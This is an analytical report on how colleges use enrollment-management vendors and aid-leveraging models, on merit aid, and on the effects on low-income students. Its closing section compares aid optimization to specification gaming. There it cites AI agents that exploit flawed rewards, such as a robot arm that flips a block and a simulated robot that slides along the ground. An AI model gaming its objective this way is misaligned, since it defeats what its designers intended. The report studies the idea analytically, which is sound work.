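It is hard to say how many colleges use these firms for financial aid. Brookings gives a figure of at least 700 institutions, which is close to the sum of the client numbers it lists for individual vendors, including about 300 for RNL and 150 for EAB. Such a sum would count a college twice if it used two vendors, and the figure covers all kinds of enrollment algorithms, not just those for financial aid.

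The news article that the House committee reposted in 2025 gives larger figures, over 350 clients for EAB and over 1,900 for RNL, but both seem to be old. EAB was already advertising "350+ clients" in its 2018 primer, and Burd gave the 1,900 figure in 2021 when describing the merger that created RNL. According to the 2025 sale announcement, RNL served more than 1,500 colleges, including those that buy only fundraising services.

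Software firms say their newer products can change awards more often. According to Liaison, colleges usually revise a traditional leveraging model once a year, while a machine-learning system can adjust individual students' awards in real time, for example when a family appeals or a rival college makes a better offer. The company says the system can also use data such as library visits to predict who will stay enrolled, so a college could use aid to keep students as well as recruit them. Liaison's description is undated and includes no results.

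At the field's annual conference in November 2026, AACRAO's executive director, Melanie Gottlieb, told Alonso that AI can make enrollment analysis more accessible to staff without a data background. If colleges move to continuous adjustment, staff will have fewer chances to review a whole award schedule before it takes effect, and the objective they chose at the start will matter more.

### Who chose the goal

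In New America's *The Story the Enrollment Management Industry Likes to Tell* (2021), Burd argues that these firms played a pivotal role in defining the goals that colleges pursue, rather than simply carrying out colleges' wishes. Their business depends on convincing presidents and boards that a college's survival requires their products, and they hire former admissions and aid officials who can sell to old colleagues. In the 2024 book *Lifting the Veil on Enrollment Management*, parts of which New America has adapted, Burd says more specifically that the firms encouraged colleges to remove the barriers between admissions and aid offices and to use merit aid to compete for affluent students.

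The opposing view is that enrollment management is a neutral set of tools. Burd quotes *The Merit Myth*, a 2020 book from Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, which argues that "the mischief stems not from the tools used, but from the ends pursued." *The Merit Myth* still faults colleges, saying that officials who would never admit to wanting fewer low-income students can use the tools to get that result, and that the complicated mathematics helps hide the choice.

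Weiner's *Algorithms Are People Too*, a reply to Brookings, makes a friendlier case for neutrality. Weiner, a data scientist who once worked for a vendor, argues that people set the terms of an optimization and could use the same models to increase economic or racial diversity. This is mathematically correct, but Weiner's own example suggests why many colleges don't do it. Hal, an imaginary enrollment manager, has a forecast of 300 students and needs 320 to avoid possible layoffs. The college has no reserve of applicants who would come at any price, so Hal can only fill the gap by offering discounts. He could choose an objective that favors access, but the college might not be able to afford it.

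Weiner also advises colleges to build their own models, partly because these would align better with their values. If that is right, a vendor's model is not perfectly neutral in practice, even if the college could configure it differently.

The known cases are mixed on how much consultants shaped colleges' goals. Burd's own chapter in the 2024 book describes a case in which the college set the goal. Clemson University's president set out in 1999 to reach the top 20 public universities in the *U.S. News* ranking, and the university turned to methods such as aid leveraging when it ran into obstacles in 2011. Georgia Nugent, a former president of Kenyon College and Illinois Wesleyan University, worked at institutions that were clients of both EAB and RNL. Nugent says that these institutions did not "just blindly" follow the algorithm, and that its suggestions sometimes conflicted with their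 values.

Eileen O'Leary, who worked in financial aid at Stonehill College in Massachusetts for 34 years and bought consulting services there, told Lieber of growing pressure to give bigger discounts to students who did not need them: "I thought financial aid was for improving access, but it no longer was." Part of that pressure came from nearby colleges whose consultants were urging them to cut prices further.

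Practitioners also disagreed about Burd's book. In *Lifting the Veil on Enrollment Management*, a review with the same title as the book, Buster-Williams (2025), an enrollment leader at George Washington University, valued the history but objected to inflammatory language and missing citations. Buster-Williams particularly wanted evidence for Burd's claim that the largest firms had sold colleges on deliberately loading low-income families with federal parent loans. Buster-Williams found Don Hossler's chapter especially revealing about the "marching orders" that presidents give their enrollment heads. McDowell, who oversees financial aid at Connecticut State Community College, was more favorable in *Book Review*, writing that the book explained the pressure on aid offices to put revenue ahead of access.

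In Inside Higher Ed, two former campus enrollment officials who now run a consulting firm called the industry's influence "somewhat overstated." They argued that presidents and trustees typically set aid policy and that consulting firms multiplied because colleges needed them. They attributed data-driven enrollment management mainly to the Justice Department, which in the early 1990s stopped most colleges from comparing their estimates of what families could pay. But Boston College was already using the practice in the 1970s, so the department's action can't explain how it began. The two consultants agreed with Burd that it is hard to justify giving scholarships to students who could pay full price while leaving low-income students with unmet need.

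The public evidence suggests that colleges had the final say over the objective, while vendors supplied default settings, examples and measures of success. EAB's primer advertised an average return on investment of 7 to 1 for its enrollment clients. A firm that sells itself on financial returns has little incentive to recommend students who bring in less money. To show that the firms changed colleges' goals, we would need records of who proposed each objective and what alternatives the college considered. In October 2025, four congressional committee leaders asked EAB for the purpose of each of its algorithms (Grassley, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), and EAB's answer would supply part of that record.

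### Why colleges find it hard to stop discounting

Nugent resisted some of the algorithm's advice and still oversaw growing merit aid at Kenyon, while publicly urging colleges to cut back. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose two similar colleges each charge $40,000 and compete for 100 affluent students, all of whom will attend one or the other. At equal prices, each college enrolls 50. If only one offers a $10,000 discount, it enrolls 80. The table shows what a college collects:

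| | Rival charges full price | Rival discounts |
|---|---|---|
| College charges full price | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |
| College discounts | $2.4 million | $1.5 million |

The college collects more by discounting, whatever its rival does. But when both discount, each still enrolls 50 students, as it would if both charged full price, and gives up $500,000 in revenue that could have gone to students with need.

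Something similar happened in Ohio, according to Burd's 2013 article in Washington Monthly. Denison University rejected merit aid in 1977 because its admissions and aid council expected "cut-throat competition" for talented students. In the 1980s Ohio Wesleyan University began offering merit aid, and other colleges responded. Denison started a small program in the late 1980s, then expanded it after losing applicants and missing enrollment targets. In 1994, on consultants' advice, it began offering up to $5,000 to students from the top half of their high school classes with SAT scores of at least 1050. Its enrollment and net tuition revenue rose. Oberlin College held out until 1993, when its faculty approved merit aid and the college also began considering applicants' ability to pay in admissions.

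Aid models can speed up this competition over discounts. EAB's primer says a falling yield means a college's aid policy is failing to keep pace with competitors. A college that follows this advice will answer a rival's discount with its own, and the rival's model will then show a falling yield too. Families have also learned to ask for more aid. Selingo describes a student who had already committed to a college in California when Syracuse University offered $80,000 over four years. The student's father asked for more, and Syracuse added $10,000 a year. A May 2026 news digest from Georgetown University noted that colleges under financial pressure were relying more on merit aid.

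Competition can also push up sticker prices. Washington Monthly's *The Student Recruitment Industrial Complex* (2024) argues that enrollment managers raised sticker prices to make room for merit discounts. *Tuition too high?* (Pavlov and Katsamakas, 2024) simulated two colleges competing for applicants who choose by ranking and aid. Sticker prices rose in four of the five scenarios and fell only when the colleges ignored the rankings. The simulation shows that competition could raise sticker prices, but it does not measure how much of the actual increase competition caused.

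The two consultants in Inside Higher Ed defend merit aid as a way to pay for need-based aid. In their example, a college charges $60,000 and offers $20,000 scholarships to students without need. If 30 students accept the offer, the college collects $1.2 million, the same as it would from 20 students at full price. If more than 20 of the 30 would have enrolled without the scholarship, the college loses tuition revenue.

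At the College of Charleston, 1,127 of the 1,249 first-year students who could afford full price received grants averaging $12,572, or about $14 million in total. Lieber concludes that the college has good reason to think most of them would not have enrolled without a large discount. The figures cannot confirm this because they do not show how many would have enrolled with a smaller discount.

Competition only partly explains why colleges offer merit aid. If presidents offered it only because their rivals did, most should have welcomed a joint agreement to stop. Burd cites an Inside Higher Ed survey of 841 presidents, in which only a quarter said they would eliminate non-need-based aid if their competitors agreed to do the same. Nearly 60 percent were against it, with more opposition at public four-year colleges (71 percent) than at private ones (48 percent). Some presidents may have doubted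 that rivals would keep such an agreement, but others probably wanted the students that merit aid brought them, whether or not their rivals offered it.

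## What happened to access as aid shifted

Public universities spend far more on students without financial need than they did in 2001, and low-income students pay more to attend than they did in the 1990s. Both trends are fairly well supported, but it is much harder to show that merit aid raised prices for poorer students, and harder still to show what aid models contributed.

### Where the aid went

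Burd's 2020 report *Crisis Point* covered 339 public universities from 2001 to 2017. In that period, the universities gave out $81 billion of their own aid, including $32 billion to students without financial need, according to a summary by Georgetown University. Higher Ed Dive reported that annual spending on these students rose from $1 billion to nearly $3 billion, adjusted for inflation. At the University of Alabama, it rose from nearly $13 million to more than $136 million.

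Need-based aid grew too, so the universities did not simply move a fixed sum from poorer students to richer ones. Higher Ed Dive reports that total aid from these universities rose from $2 billion in 2001 to $8.6 billion in 2017, so need-based aid must have roughly kept pace with merit aid over the whole period, although merit aid grew faster after 2014. But need grew faster than the aid meant to cover it. *The Shifting Role of Institutional Aid*, a 2026 report from NACAC, the association of college admission counselors, cites the same research as showing that the average share of need these universities met fell from 72 to 66 percent.

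Merit aid has kept spreading at public universities. Brookings found that the share of first-year students without financial need who received it rose from 35.7 percent in 2019-20 to 41.0 percent in 2024-25 at flagships and other research-intensive public universities, and from 36.6 to 45.0 percent at other public universities. At most types of college, the average award fell after inflation, so merit aid grew mainly because more students received it.

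Brookings also describes a much steeper rise since 2012-13, which may partly reflect a change in the measure. It cites a study in which 18 percent of public colleges gave merit aid to at least a fifth of their freshmen who had no financial need. By 2024-25, 54.5 percent of flagship and research universities and 67.8 percent of other public universities did so. But Money, reporting on what appears to be the same study, describes the threshold as a fifth of all freshmen. If half of a college's freshmen have no need and 30 percent of those receive merit aid, the college meets the threshold Brookings describes but not the one Money describes, because those recipients are only 15 percent of all freshmen.

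NACAC's analysis shows which students received the money. It uses a federal survey of almost 150,000 undergraduates in 2019-20 and focuses on full-time students who depend on their parents. The table compares the lowest- and highest-income quarters of these students. Each median includes only students who received that kind of grant.

| Grants from the college | Public, lowest income | Public, highest income | Private, lowest income | Private, highest income |
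|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received merit aid | 27% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| Median merit award | $2,500 | $4,387 | $13,530 | $18,000 |
| Received need-based aid | 28% | 6% | 52% | 26% |
| Median need-based award | $3,000 | $2,150 | $11,200 | $11,400 |
| Received any grant | 47% | 37% | 76% | 66% |
| Median total grant | $3,374 | $4,000 | $18,200 | $19,214 |

NACAC emphasizes that among aid recipients, the richest got more in total than the poorest, but poorer students were more likely to get something. More strikingly, the aid followed need only loosely. At private colleges, a quarter of the richest students received "need-based" grants, and their median award was about the same as the poorest students'. High sticker prices help explain this, since even a family with an income of $200,000 can have financial need at an expensive college.

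Compared with 1999-2000, the share of students with merit aid was 18 percentage points higher at public universities and 19 points higher at private colleges. The share with need-based aid rose by 10 points at public universities and fell slightly at private colleges. The median merit award at private colleges grew by 136 percent after inflation, compared with 60 percent for need-based awards. At public universities, need-based awards grew faster in size than merit awards.

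### What low-income students pay

Phillip Levine, the Wellesley College economist who wrote the 2026 Brookings series, used earlier rounds of the same federal survey to track net prices, and New America's *New Data Analysis Shows How Financial Aid Leveraging Is Harming Low-Income Students* (2024) reports his results. In-state public university students with family incomes under $50,000 paid an average of $12,500 in 1995-96 and $18,000 in 2019-20, after adjusting for inflation. At private colleges, the price for this income group rose from $20,000 to $25,000 by 2007-08 and then stayed there.

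Over the same 24 years, the share of affluent in-state students paying full price at public universities fell from 79 to 47 percent. Affluent students still pay the most, and their net prices also rose because sticker prices increased faster than discounts. Net price includes housing and food, so some of the increase for poorer students may be unrelated to aid policy.

In *Undermining Pell*, Burd (2018) examined the net price that 584 public four-year colleges charged students from families with incomes of $30,000 or less. In 2015-16, 52 percent of the colleges charged these students more than $10,000, up from 34 percent five years earlier. Inflation alone would push some colleges past $10,000, but 71 percent of them raised their net price for these students by more than inflation. The federal data cover only first-time, full-time, in-state students who receive federal aid.

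Some evidence points the other way. Dotson (2022), in *Giving or Gaining?*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, cites a study by Cook and Turner, who found that in-state pricing at public research universities had favored the lowest-income students even as tuition rose. They also warned that lower prices are clearly good news only if low-income enrollment holds steady or grows. This caution applies to every net price figure here, because the figures leave out anyone who could not afford to enroll. If the students with the largest funding gaps go elsewhere, a university's average net price for poor students can fall while its access gets worse.

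The enrollment record is mixed. Burd reports that nearly two-thirds of selective public universities enrolled a smaller share of students from the bottom 40 percent of the income scale than they had in the late 1990s. Ithaka S+R's *Federal Policies for Increasing Socioeconomic Diversity at Selective Colleges and Universities* covers a later, shorter period, 2012-13 to 2018-19, when the share of Pell Grant recipients rose at about half of the 102 most selective institutions and fell at about half. Several elite colleges have reported higher Pell shares since then, but Park, in *Economic Diversity Is Ticking Up at Elite Colleges*, attributes most of the gains between 2023 and 2025 to a 2024 rule change that made more students eligible for the grant.

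### The University of Maine's price match

In 2015 the University of Maine was short of money and students. The state had cut its higher education budget after the 2008 financial crisis, and Burd puts the resulting deficit at $75 million. Maine also had the oldest population in the country and a shrinking number of high school graduates. In-state enrollment across the university system had just fallen 4.2 percent in a year, to 23,707, according to Mainebiz.

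Joel Wincowski became the university's interim head of enrollment that August. He told The Chronicle of Higher Education that the university had been relying on "standard solutions from consultants" for its pricing. The new program, Flagship Match, was a public offer to students from Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Vermont. Anyone from those states with a 3.0 grade average and an SAT score of 1050 could attend for the tuition and fees that their own state's flagship charged residents.

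The University of Maine chose the six states partly because their flagships were expensive. Matching the lower in-state prices in Maryland or New York would not have brought in enough money. Maine was also losing students to the six states' flagships, which enrolled a quarter of the out-of-state students who turned it down, according to the university.

Students from other states got flat discounts from the out-of-state price of $29,480, regardless of family income. Those who met the academic standard got $13,200 off and paid $16,280. The others got $9,000 off and paid $20,480. Both groups still paid more than Maine residents, which is why Inside Higher Ed could describe the program as a way to increase net tuition revenue.

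By May 2016, 883 students from the program's six states had committed, 325 more than a year earlier. AACRAO's *The New Out-of-State Pricing Pitch* (2016) reports that all out-of-state commitments rose 54 percent, with no major change in the students' academic level. Some of the students who committed did not arrive in the fall. University of Maine's *AP, New York Times report on success of Flagship Match* reports a final gain of about 250 out-of-state freshmen in a class that grew 9 percent to 2,260.

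Burd found that over the next few years, the university nearly tripled its spending on aid for students without financial need, and the share of non-needy freshmen with such awards rose from about 15 to 29 percent. It also covered a smaller share of financial need. The net price for its lowest-income freshmen was $12,638 when the program began and then started to rise. Burd concludes that the university was generous to affluent students at the expense of poorer Mainers.

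The timing fits that conclusion but does not establish it, because Burd does not compare the university with another or say how much the net price rose. One supporting figure is also doubtful. Burd says the out-of-state share of students nearly doubled in two years to 36 percent, but Mainebiz put it at about 30 percent when the program began, so either they counted different groups or one is wrong.

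The university's provost, Jeffrey Hecker, gave a different account of where the money went. He said that out-of-state students' tuition helped keep in-state tuition low, and called this "a win-win for the state of Maine" in Bangor Daily News' *UMaine has wooed students from across the Northeast* (2016). The university also promised to match the aid that any other New England land-grant university offered a Maine resident. These policies could help low-income students, but a tuition freeze benefits rich and poor residents equally. Spending the same money on need-based grants would do more for access.

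Ten years later the system depended on this income. In *University of Maine System Testimony Regarding LD 1255*, Warren (2025) told legislators that out-of-state enrollment had grown by nearly 60 percent since the program began. LD 1255 would have extended in-state tuition to students registered to vote in Maine, and Warren said replacing the lost revenue could cost the state up to $80.14 million a year. The testimony does not show how much of that revenue reached low-income students.

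The University of Maine introduced Flagship Match, a short list of prices that any family could read, as an alternative to its consultants' advice. Aid for students without need still tripled. A university under pressure to raise revenue can shift aid toward these students without using a model to set individual awards.

### Whether merit aid displaced poorer students

Several studies follow many colleges over time to see whether low-income enrollment fell as merit aid grew. In *Crafting a class* (2006), Ehrenberg, Zhang and Levin studied the 100 colleges that enrolled the most National Merit Scholars, students chosen partly for their scores on a standardized test. Some colleges pay for National Merit scholarships themselves. When a college funded these scholarships for a larger share of its first-year students, the share of its undergraduates with Pell Grants tended to fall. Inside Higher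 Ed reported that the relationship was strongest at the colleges with the most National Merit Scholars.

This is a correlation among colleges that were especially eager for high test scores. A college trying to rise in the rankings might fund more merit scholarships and, in the same years, recruit at wealthier high schools. Pell enrollment would then fall even if the scholarships had displaced nobody.

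Griffith (2011), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, found that after private colleges adopted merit aid, their enrollment of low-income and minority students fell, particularly at the more selective colleges. Students' net costs rose at middle-tier and bottom-tier colleges. Following colleges through a policy change is more informative than comparing colleges with and without merit aid. But colleges choose when to adopt merit aid, and many do so because they are already losing students or money, as Denison did. That trouble could itself lead them to cut need-based aid.

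In *Tuition Rich, Mission Poor* (2016), Jaquette, Curs and Posselt found that as the share of nonresidents at public research universities grew, the share of low-income students fell. The decline was steeper at prestigious universities and in states with high poverty. Out-of-state students tend to be richer, partly because few universities offer poor students from other states enough aid to attend. Dotson calculated that an out-of-state student with a family income of $30,000 would have to pay $44,715 a year to attend Penn State.

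A falling share of low-income students does not necessarily mean that anyone lost a place. Suppose a university has 1,000 students, 300 of them from low-income families, and adds 200 nonresidents, 20 of them low-income. The number of low-income students rises to 320, but their share falls from 30 to about 27 percent. Neither this study's abstract nor Griffith's gives an effect size, so it is unclear whether the typical loss was large.

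Curs and Jaquette (2016), in *Crowded Out?*, addressed displacement more directly by counting resident freshmen at 159 public research universities from 1992-93 to 2013-14. They needed a change in nonresident enrollment unrelated to a university's own plans for residents, so they used other states' scholarship programs. If Georgia offers larger scholarships to Georgians who stay in the state, fewer will attend the University of Alabama, but Alabama residents' demand for places should not change. Any rise in resident enrollment at Alabama would then suggest that Georgians had been taking residents' places.

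The study found no effect across all the universities. At the 17 most prestigious ones, 15 additional nonresident freshmen displaced about nine residents, though the estimate just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). A more serious weakness is that other states' scholarships did not reliably change nonresident enrollment at these 17 universities, so the method is least reliable where it found an effect. The study also counts residents of all incomes, so it doesn't show how many of the displaced students were poor.

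None of this research measures the effect of an aid model. No public study appears to have compared colleges before and after they hired an aid consultant. Such a study would need the dates of many private contracts and a way to separate the consultant's effect from whatever problem led the college to hire one. The national datasets record how much aid students received and what their families earned, but not whether an aid officer, a consultant's grid or a search program set the award. The access losses in these studies are therefore at most evidence about the policies that the models helped colleges carry out.

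### Whether discounts pay for need-based aid

Colleges' main defense of merit aid is that affluent students who get discounts still bring in money for poorer ones. Whether they do depends on how many would have enrolled without the discount, as the two consultants' scholarship example showed. The discounted students must also pay more than it costs to add a place, and the college must spend the surplus on students with need.

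The argument is stronger at colleges where students without need pay more than the college spends to educate them. At private colleges with small endowments, students without need who received merit aid paid an average of $46,834 in 2024-25, while core educational spending was roughly $40,000 a student, according to Brookings. The surplus is at most $6,800 per student, and probably less, because the price includes books and personal expenses that don't go to the college. At public flagships and wealthier private colleges, students without need do not pay more than average core spending, so by this measure there is no surplus to share.

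At a college with empty places, one more student costs less than the average spending per student, so even a heavily discounted student could bring in more money than they cost. At a full college, a discounted student takes a place that someone else could have had. The defense is therefore most plausible at colleges struggling to fill their classes and least plausible at selective ones. Griffith's results fit this pattern, since low-income enrollment fell most at more selective colleges.

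Public universities show little sign of passing the money on. *Do Nonresident Students Affect Prices for In-State Students at Public Colleges?* (2019), by the higher education researcher Robert Kelchen, followed 505 public four-year colleges from 2000-01 to 2013-14. Increases in the nonresident share had no systematic relationship with the sticker or net prices that residents paid a year later. This result weakens the defense but doesn't refute it, because universities often recruit out of state when they are short of money, and in-state prices might have risen even more without the extra students. The study also looked at residents in general, so it could miss a transfer from richer residents to poorer ones.

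Enrolling more nonresidents may also bring in less money than universities expect. In *An Exploration of Nonresident Student Enrollment and Institutional Finances at Public Universities*, Kelchen found that as the nonresident share rose at 526 public universities, tuition revenue per student fell, and spending per student often fell too. One possible reason is that universities had to offer larger discounts to attract more nonresidents. Total revenue could still have grown if enrollment did, but a university with less to spend on each student would find it hard to increase need-based aid.

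Competition could eventually remove the surplus even where it exists. Brookings warns that colleges may offer such large discounts for a limited supply of affluent students that most of the extra revenue is "competed away." This competition is most advanced among private colleges with small endowments, which also have the most favorable cost figures. Almost two-thirds of them give merit aid to more than 80 percent of their students without financial need.

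### State funding cuts as a rival explanation

The state funding cuts that pushed public universities toward out-of-state students could also explain much of the drop in low-income enrollment as merit aid grew. If the universities also raised tuition for residents, low-income enrollment could have fallen even if merit aid had no effect on poor students. If cuts were the main cause, universities should recruit more affluent students after cuts and fewer when funding recovers, and colleges without state funding should have had less reason to discount tuition.

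The Boston Fed reports that state appropriations per student fell by 44 percent in real terms between 2001 and 2013. Curs and Jaquette cite their own earlier study, which found that public universities enrolled more nonresident freshmen after their appropriations declined. At the University of California, for example, state funding fell from $2.91 billion in 2007-08 to $2.03 billion in 2011-12. Between 2006-07 and 2015-16, its nonresident freshmen increased from 1,788 to 8,926, while resident freshmen fell from 33,530 to 32,630.

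The growth of merit aid at private colleges in the 1980s is harder to explain by cuts in state funding, because those colleges had no state appropriations to lose. At public universities, merit aid was still spreading in 2024 even though state funding had recovered. State appropriations per student at public institutions were $11,863 in constant dollars that year, the same as in 1999, according to NACAC, while net tuition revenue per student was 50 percent higher. Defenders of the funding explanation can reply that the cost of running a college has risen faster than inflation, so the same real amount now covers a smaller share of it.

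State policy affects what poor students pay. Burd found that in 2015-16, in-state freshmen with family incomes of $30,000 or less paid an average of $6,325 at public four-year colleges in Indiana and $14,281 in Pennsylvania. That difference of nearly $8,000 is larger than the $5,500 national increase Levine found over 24 years for a somewhat broader income group. Aid models are therefore unlikely to be the main reason prices differ so much between states.

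The most likely explanation combines the two causes. Funding cuts made revenue more urgent, merit aid gave universities a way to raise it, and competition made the discounts hard to withdraw once funding improved. A model could make this strategy more effective, but the available data do not show by how much.

### Graduation and debt

A model that maximizes first-year enrollment counts a student who leaves after a semester the same as one who graduates. Similarly, net tuition revenue doesn't reflect family debt, because $10,000 in tuition counts the same whether the family borrows it or pays from savings.

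NACAC found that students in the lower half of the income distribution had median unmet need of about $12,000 a year at public universities and more than $16,000 at private colleges. For the highest-income quarter, the figures were $0 and $600. At public universities, two-thirds of the lowest-income students worked, earning a median of just over $8,000, and 45 percent took out loans. NACAC concludes that work and loans could just about cover these students' costs at public universities but not at private colleges.

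New America criticizes colleges for steering poor families toward federal Parent PLUS loans, which in 2024 let parents borrow up to the full cost of attendance. Parents can owe this money even if the student doesn't graduate, and they generally cannot discharge it in bankruptcy. If they default, the government can take part of their wages or Social Security benefits.

Borrowing could raise or lower a student's chance of graduating. A loan can let a student take more classes instead of working long hours, but a student may also leave early to avoid more debt. The national figures on borrowing cannot show which effect is larger, because students who borrow differ from those who don't.

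The evidence on grants is much stronger. Angrist, Autor and Pallais (2022), in *Marginal Effects of Merit Aid for Low-Income Students*, worked with a Nebraska foundation that randomly assigned scholarships among thousands of students from low-income, minority or first-generation college families. Among students aiming for four-year colleges, the awards raised bachelor's degree completion by about 8 percentage points. Because the awards were random, differences in ability or motivation are unlikely to explain the gain.

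Most of the gain came from students who would otherwise have been unlikely to pursue a four-year program. A college that wanted more graduates would have good reason to look for such students, and a college that only wanted higher enrollment might too. A college maximizing revenue would fund them only if they could still pay more than they cost to teach. The foundation paid for the Nebraska scholarships, so the trial does not show how many a college could afford from its own budget.

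## Whether these cases count as specification gaming

Higher prices for low-income students do not by themselves show that a proxy overrode a college's goal. For that to be true, four conditions have to hold:

- The college stated the goal.
- The college or its vendor optimized a quantity that differed from the goal.
- The optimization was strong enough to change who received aid.
- The goal suffered as a result.

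None of these conditions requires a machine. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) collects about 60 examples from artificial agents, but it also applies the term to a student who copies someone else's homework and gets a good mark without learning the material. Aid leveraging could therefore qualify even though people still do most of the work.

### How well the evidence meets the conditions

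Many colleges state an access goal, but they rarely attach it to a particular scholarship fund. Boston College does promise to meet full need, which is a specific enough commitment that it could be violated. The University of Washington's scholarship had no access goal for the search to override. The case for specification gaming is stronger for aid budgets as a whole. According to New America, low-income students gained more access to college between the 1950s and the 1970s than in any earlier period, under aid policies that many private colleges abandoned when money ran short.

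The evidence is strongest on what the models optimize. A college can choose any measurable objective, but Brookings considers total enrollment and total net tuition the most likely choices because they are easy to calculate and match what admissions offices already want. Colleges do have alternatives. Tzanoulinou and colleagues reviewed two aid studies, one with a search that scored only enrollment and another with a search that also scored affordability and access. Some colleges that optimize by hand also weigh diversity or the share of students' financial need they meet, so their objectives are closer to their stated goals.

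The effect of the optimization is less clear. One vendor that Brookings cites advertises a 10 percent increase in enrollment, and Washington's gain of nearly three percentage points was measured without a comparison group. Brookings also points out that colleges practiced enrollment management long before they had these algorithms, and that the algorithms made it more precise without changing the colleges' incentives. The University of Maine shifted its aid using only a public price list. If "optimization" includes people comparing a few award schedules, it clearly moved large sums of money, but the evidence that software added much comes mostly from vendors and one university.

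The link between the optimization and the harm is the weakest part of the case. Higher Ed Dive reports that in Burd's 2026 study, families with incomes of $30,000 or less faced an average charge of $18,000 after aid, at least 60 percent of their annual income, at the colleges he examined. Burd blames aid leveraging, but a high net price could have other causes. The merit aid studies described earlier are more informative, but they measured policies rather than models.

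It is reasonable to say that many colleges optimized something other than their stated goal, and some low-income students probably lost aid or a place as a result. But no public study has shown that an aid model caused such a loss at a particular college.

### Whether revenue was the real goal

All of this assumes that colleges meant what they said about access. If a college's leaders wanted revenue and kept the mission statement for show, a model that maximized revenue did what they intended. People could fairly accuse the leaders of hypocrisy, but the case would not count as specification gaming.

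This objection has considerable support. *The Merit Myth* argues that complicated mathematics helps colleges hide their choices. Most of the presidents in the survey described earlier would not have given up merit aid even if their competitors had agreed to do the same. Researchers who see a boat driving in circles to collect points change the scoring, but many colleges have renewed their consultants' contracts despite having had decades to notice the results.

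The objection is convincing for some colleges, but it assumes each college has a single goal. *Financial Aid and Enrollment* (Baum, 2015), a guide for college trustees, describes aid as a budget that serves several purposes. In Baum's example, a college charging $50,000 can offer a $10,000 discount to a student who could pay in full, or a $30,000 award to a lower-income student. It collects $40,000 from the first student and $20,000 from the second. An aid director can sincerely want to enroll the lower-income student and still need the extra $20,000 the first student would pay.

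It is hard to prove that a college sincerely wants to expand access. The two former enrollment officials who wrote in Inside Higher Ed say that most enrollment managers they know are committed to access, but they are speaking for their own profession. Behavior that costs a college money is better evidence. Oberlin admitted students without considering their ability to pay until 1993, which is hard to explain if its interest in access was only for show.

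If leaders have several goals, the classification depends on whether they knowingly accepted the trade-off. Suppose a president compares two aid schedules, sees that the more profitable one will enroll 20 fewer low-income students, and chooses it anyway. Others may dislike that decision, but the president made it knowingly, so the proxy did not override the goal. If the software displayed only revenue and total enrollment, the president could not take the loss of low-income students into account, and the proxy can fairly be said to have overridden the goal.

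Governing boards are especially likely to miss the trade-off. Baum warns that many trustees, who can set aid policy only at the broadest level, may find it obscure, and that consultants' priorities may differ from the college's. PBS cites an older survey in which nearly a third of trustees received no financial training and more than a quarter admitted doing little financial oversight. Times Higher Education's *US college trustees must push back on tuition fee increases* describes boards' role as "sometimes unknowing."

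A board could therefore approve a target of 5 percent more net tuition revenue without learning which students the college would have to turn away. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract that cannot spell out everything its writers want. The board's target is incomplete in the same way, because it does not require the college to keep enrolling as many Pell Grant recipients as before, though the trustees may assume it will.

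None of these sources describes how a particular board made an aid decision, so it is unclear how many trustees were really unaware, and some may have preferred not to ask.

Solvency complicates the objection further, because a college that wants access also has to want revenue. Baum calls financial strength a prerequisite for equitable opportunity. But a college needs enough revenue to stay open, which is different from needing as much as possible. Suppose a college can choose among three award schedules:

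| Schedule | Net tuition revenue | Low-income students |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5.4 million | 30 |
| B | $5.1 million | 45 |
| C | $4.8 million | 60 |

If the college needs $5 million to cover its costs, it picks A if it wants to maximize revenue and B if it wants to enroll as many low-income students as it can afford. If it needs $5.3 million, it picks A either way, and nobody can tell from the awards whether it cares about access. Solvency is therefore a good defense for a college close to failure, but not for one with money to spare. More colleges may soon be able to use this defense. Manhattan Institute's *When College Doesn't Pay* cites a projection that the number of high school graduates will fall by 13 percent between 2025 and 2041, and warns that some colleges may fail.

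*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models a mistake like that of a college that maximizes revenue when it only needs enough of it. An agent can stay at an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a step toward a final goal, or move on to the final goal. Reaching the final goal earns *M* points but is followed by a long wait with little reward. If the designers also award *M*/20 points for each moment the agent spends at the intermediate goal, it earns the highest average score by never leaving. A college can similarly count each year's surplus as a success and never spend it on access.

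### A bad objective or a discovered exploit

Krakovna and colleagues trace specification gaming to the way people specify a task, rather than to a flaw in the algorithm. A bad objective is therefore part of every case. The best-known examples also involve a solution that surprised the designers. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for raising the bottom face of the red block. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

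Nobody who wrote that reward was hoping for an upside-down block. But a college that scores award schedules by revenue should expect to get schedules that bring in revenue. A bad objective can do plenty of harm without a clever exploit, as when a health-care algorithm used patients' past costs to represent their medical needs. The features of aid leveraging vary in this respect:

| Feature | How it arises | Bad objective or exploit |
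|---|---|---|
| Scoring schedules by revenue | Leaders choose the score or accept a vendor's default | Bad objective, if the college wants access |
| Giving larger awards for higher test scores | People write the rule into the award grid | Bad objective, if the college wants access |
| Ignoring whether students graduate | The score stops at enrollment | Bad objective |
| Creating a tier of very small awards at Washington | The search favored small awards, and administrators approved them | Neither, since more enrollment was what the university wanted |
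| Making no offer to a low-income student | The student needs an award that costs more than it brings in | Mostly a bad objective |
| Counting any student above a 22 percent chance as enrolled | The scoring had a flaw that the search could use | Exploit, if it affected the awards |

The low-income student in the earlier worked example is the hardest case to classify. The revenue rule does not include income, so a trustee who approved it might be surprised that it drops this student. In that respect the result looks like an exploit. But reaching it requires nothing clever. An aid officer with a calculator would get the same answer, and an experienced one would probably predict it. The result is better described as a foreseeable effect of a bad objective, although the people who approved the objective may not have foreseen it.

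Brookings describes how the same thing could happen with race. If Black applicants needed more aid than white applicants before their chances of enrolling rose much, an optimizer would tend to give Black applicants less, even without data on race. Applicants who apply to only a few colleges could also get less aid, because a larger scholarship may do less to change their decisions. Brookings had no data from colleges to check how often either happens.

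The University of Washington's scoring flaw is the best candidate for a real exploit. It apparently let a tiny rise in a student's chance of enrolling count as a whole extra student. A search that used this flaw would resemble a simulated walking robot described by Krakovna and colleagues. The robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because the simulator's physics allowed it. An enrollment model is also a simulation, and a search can exploit its errors.

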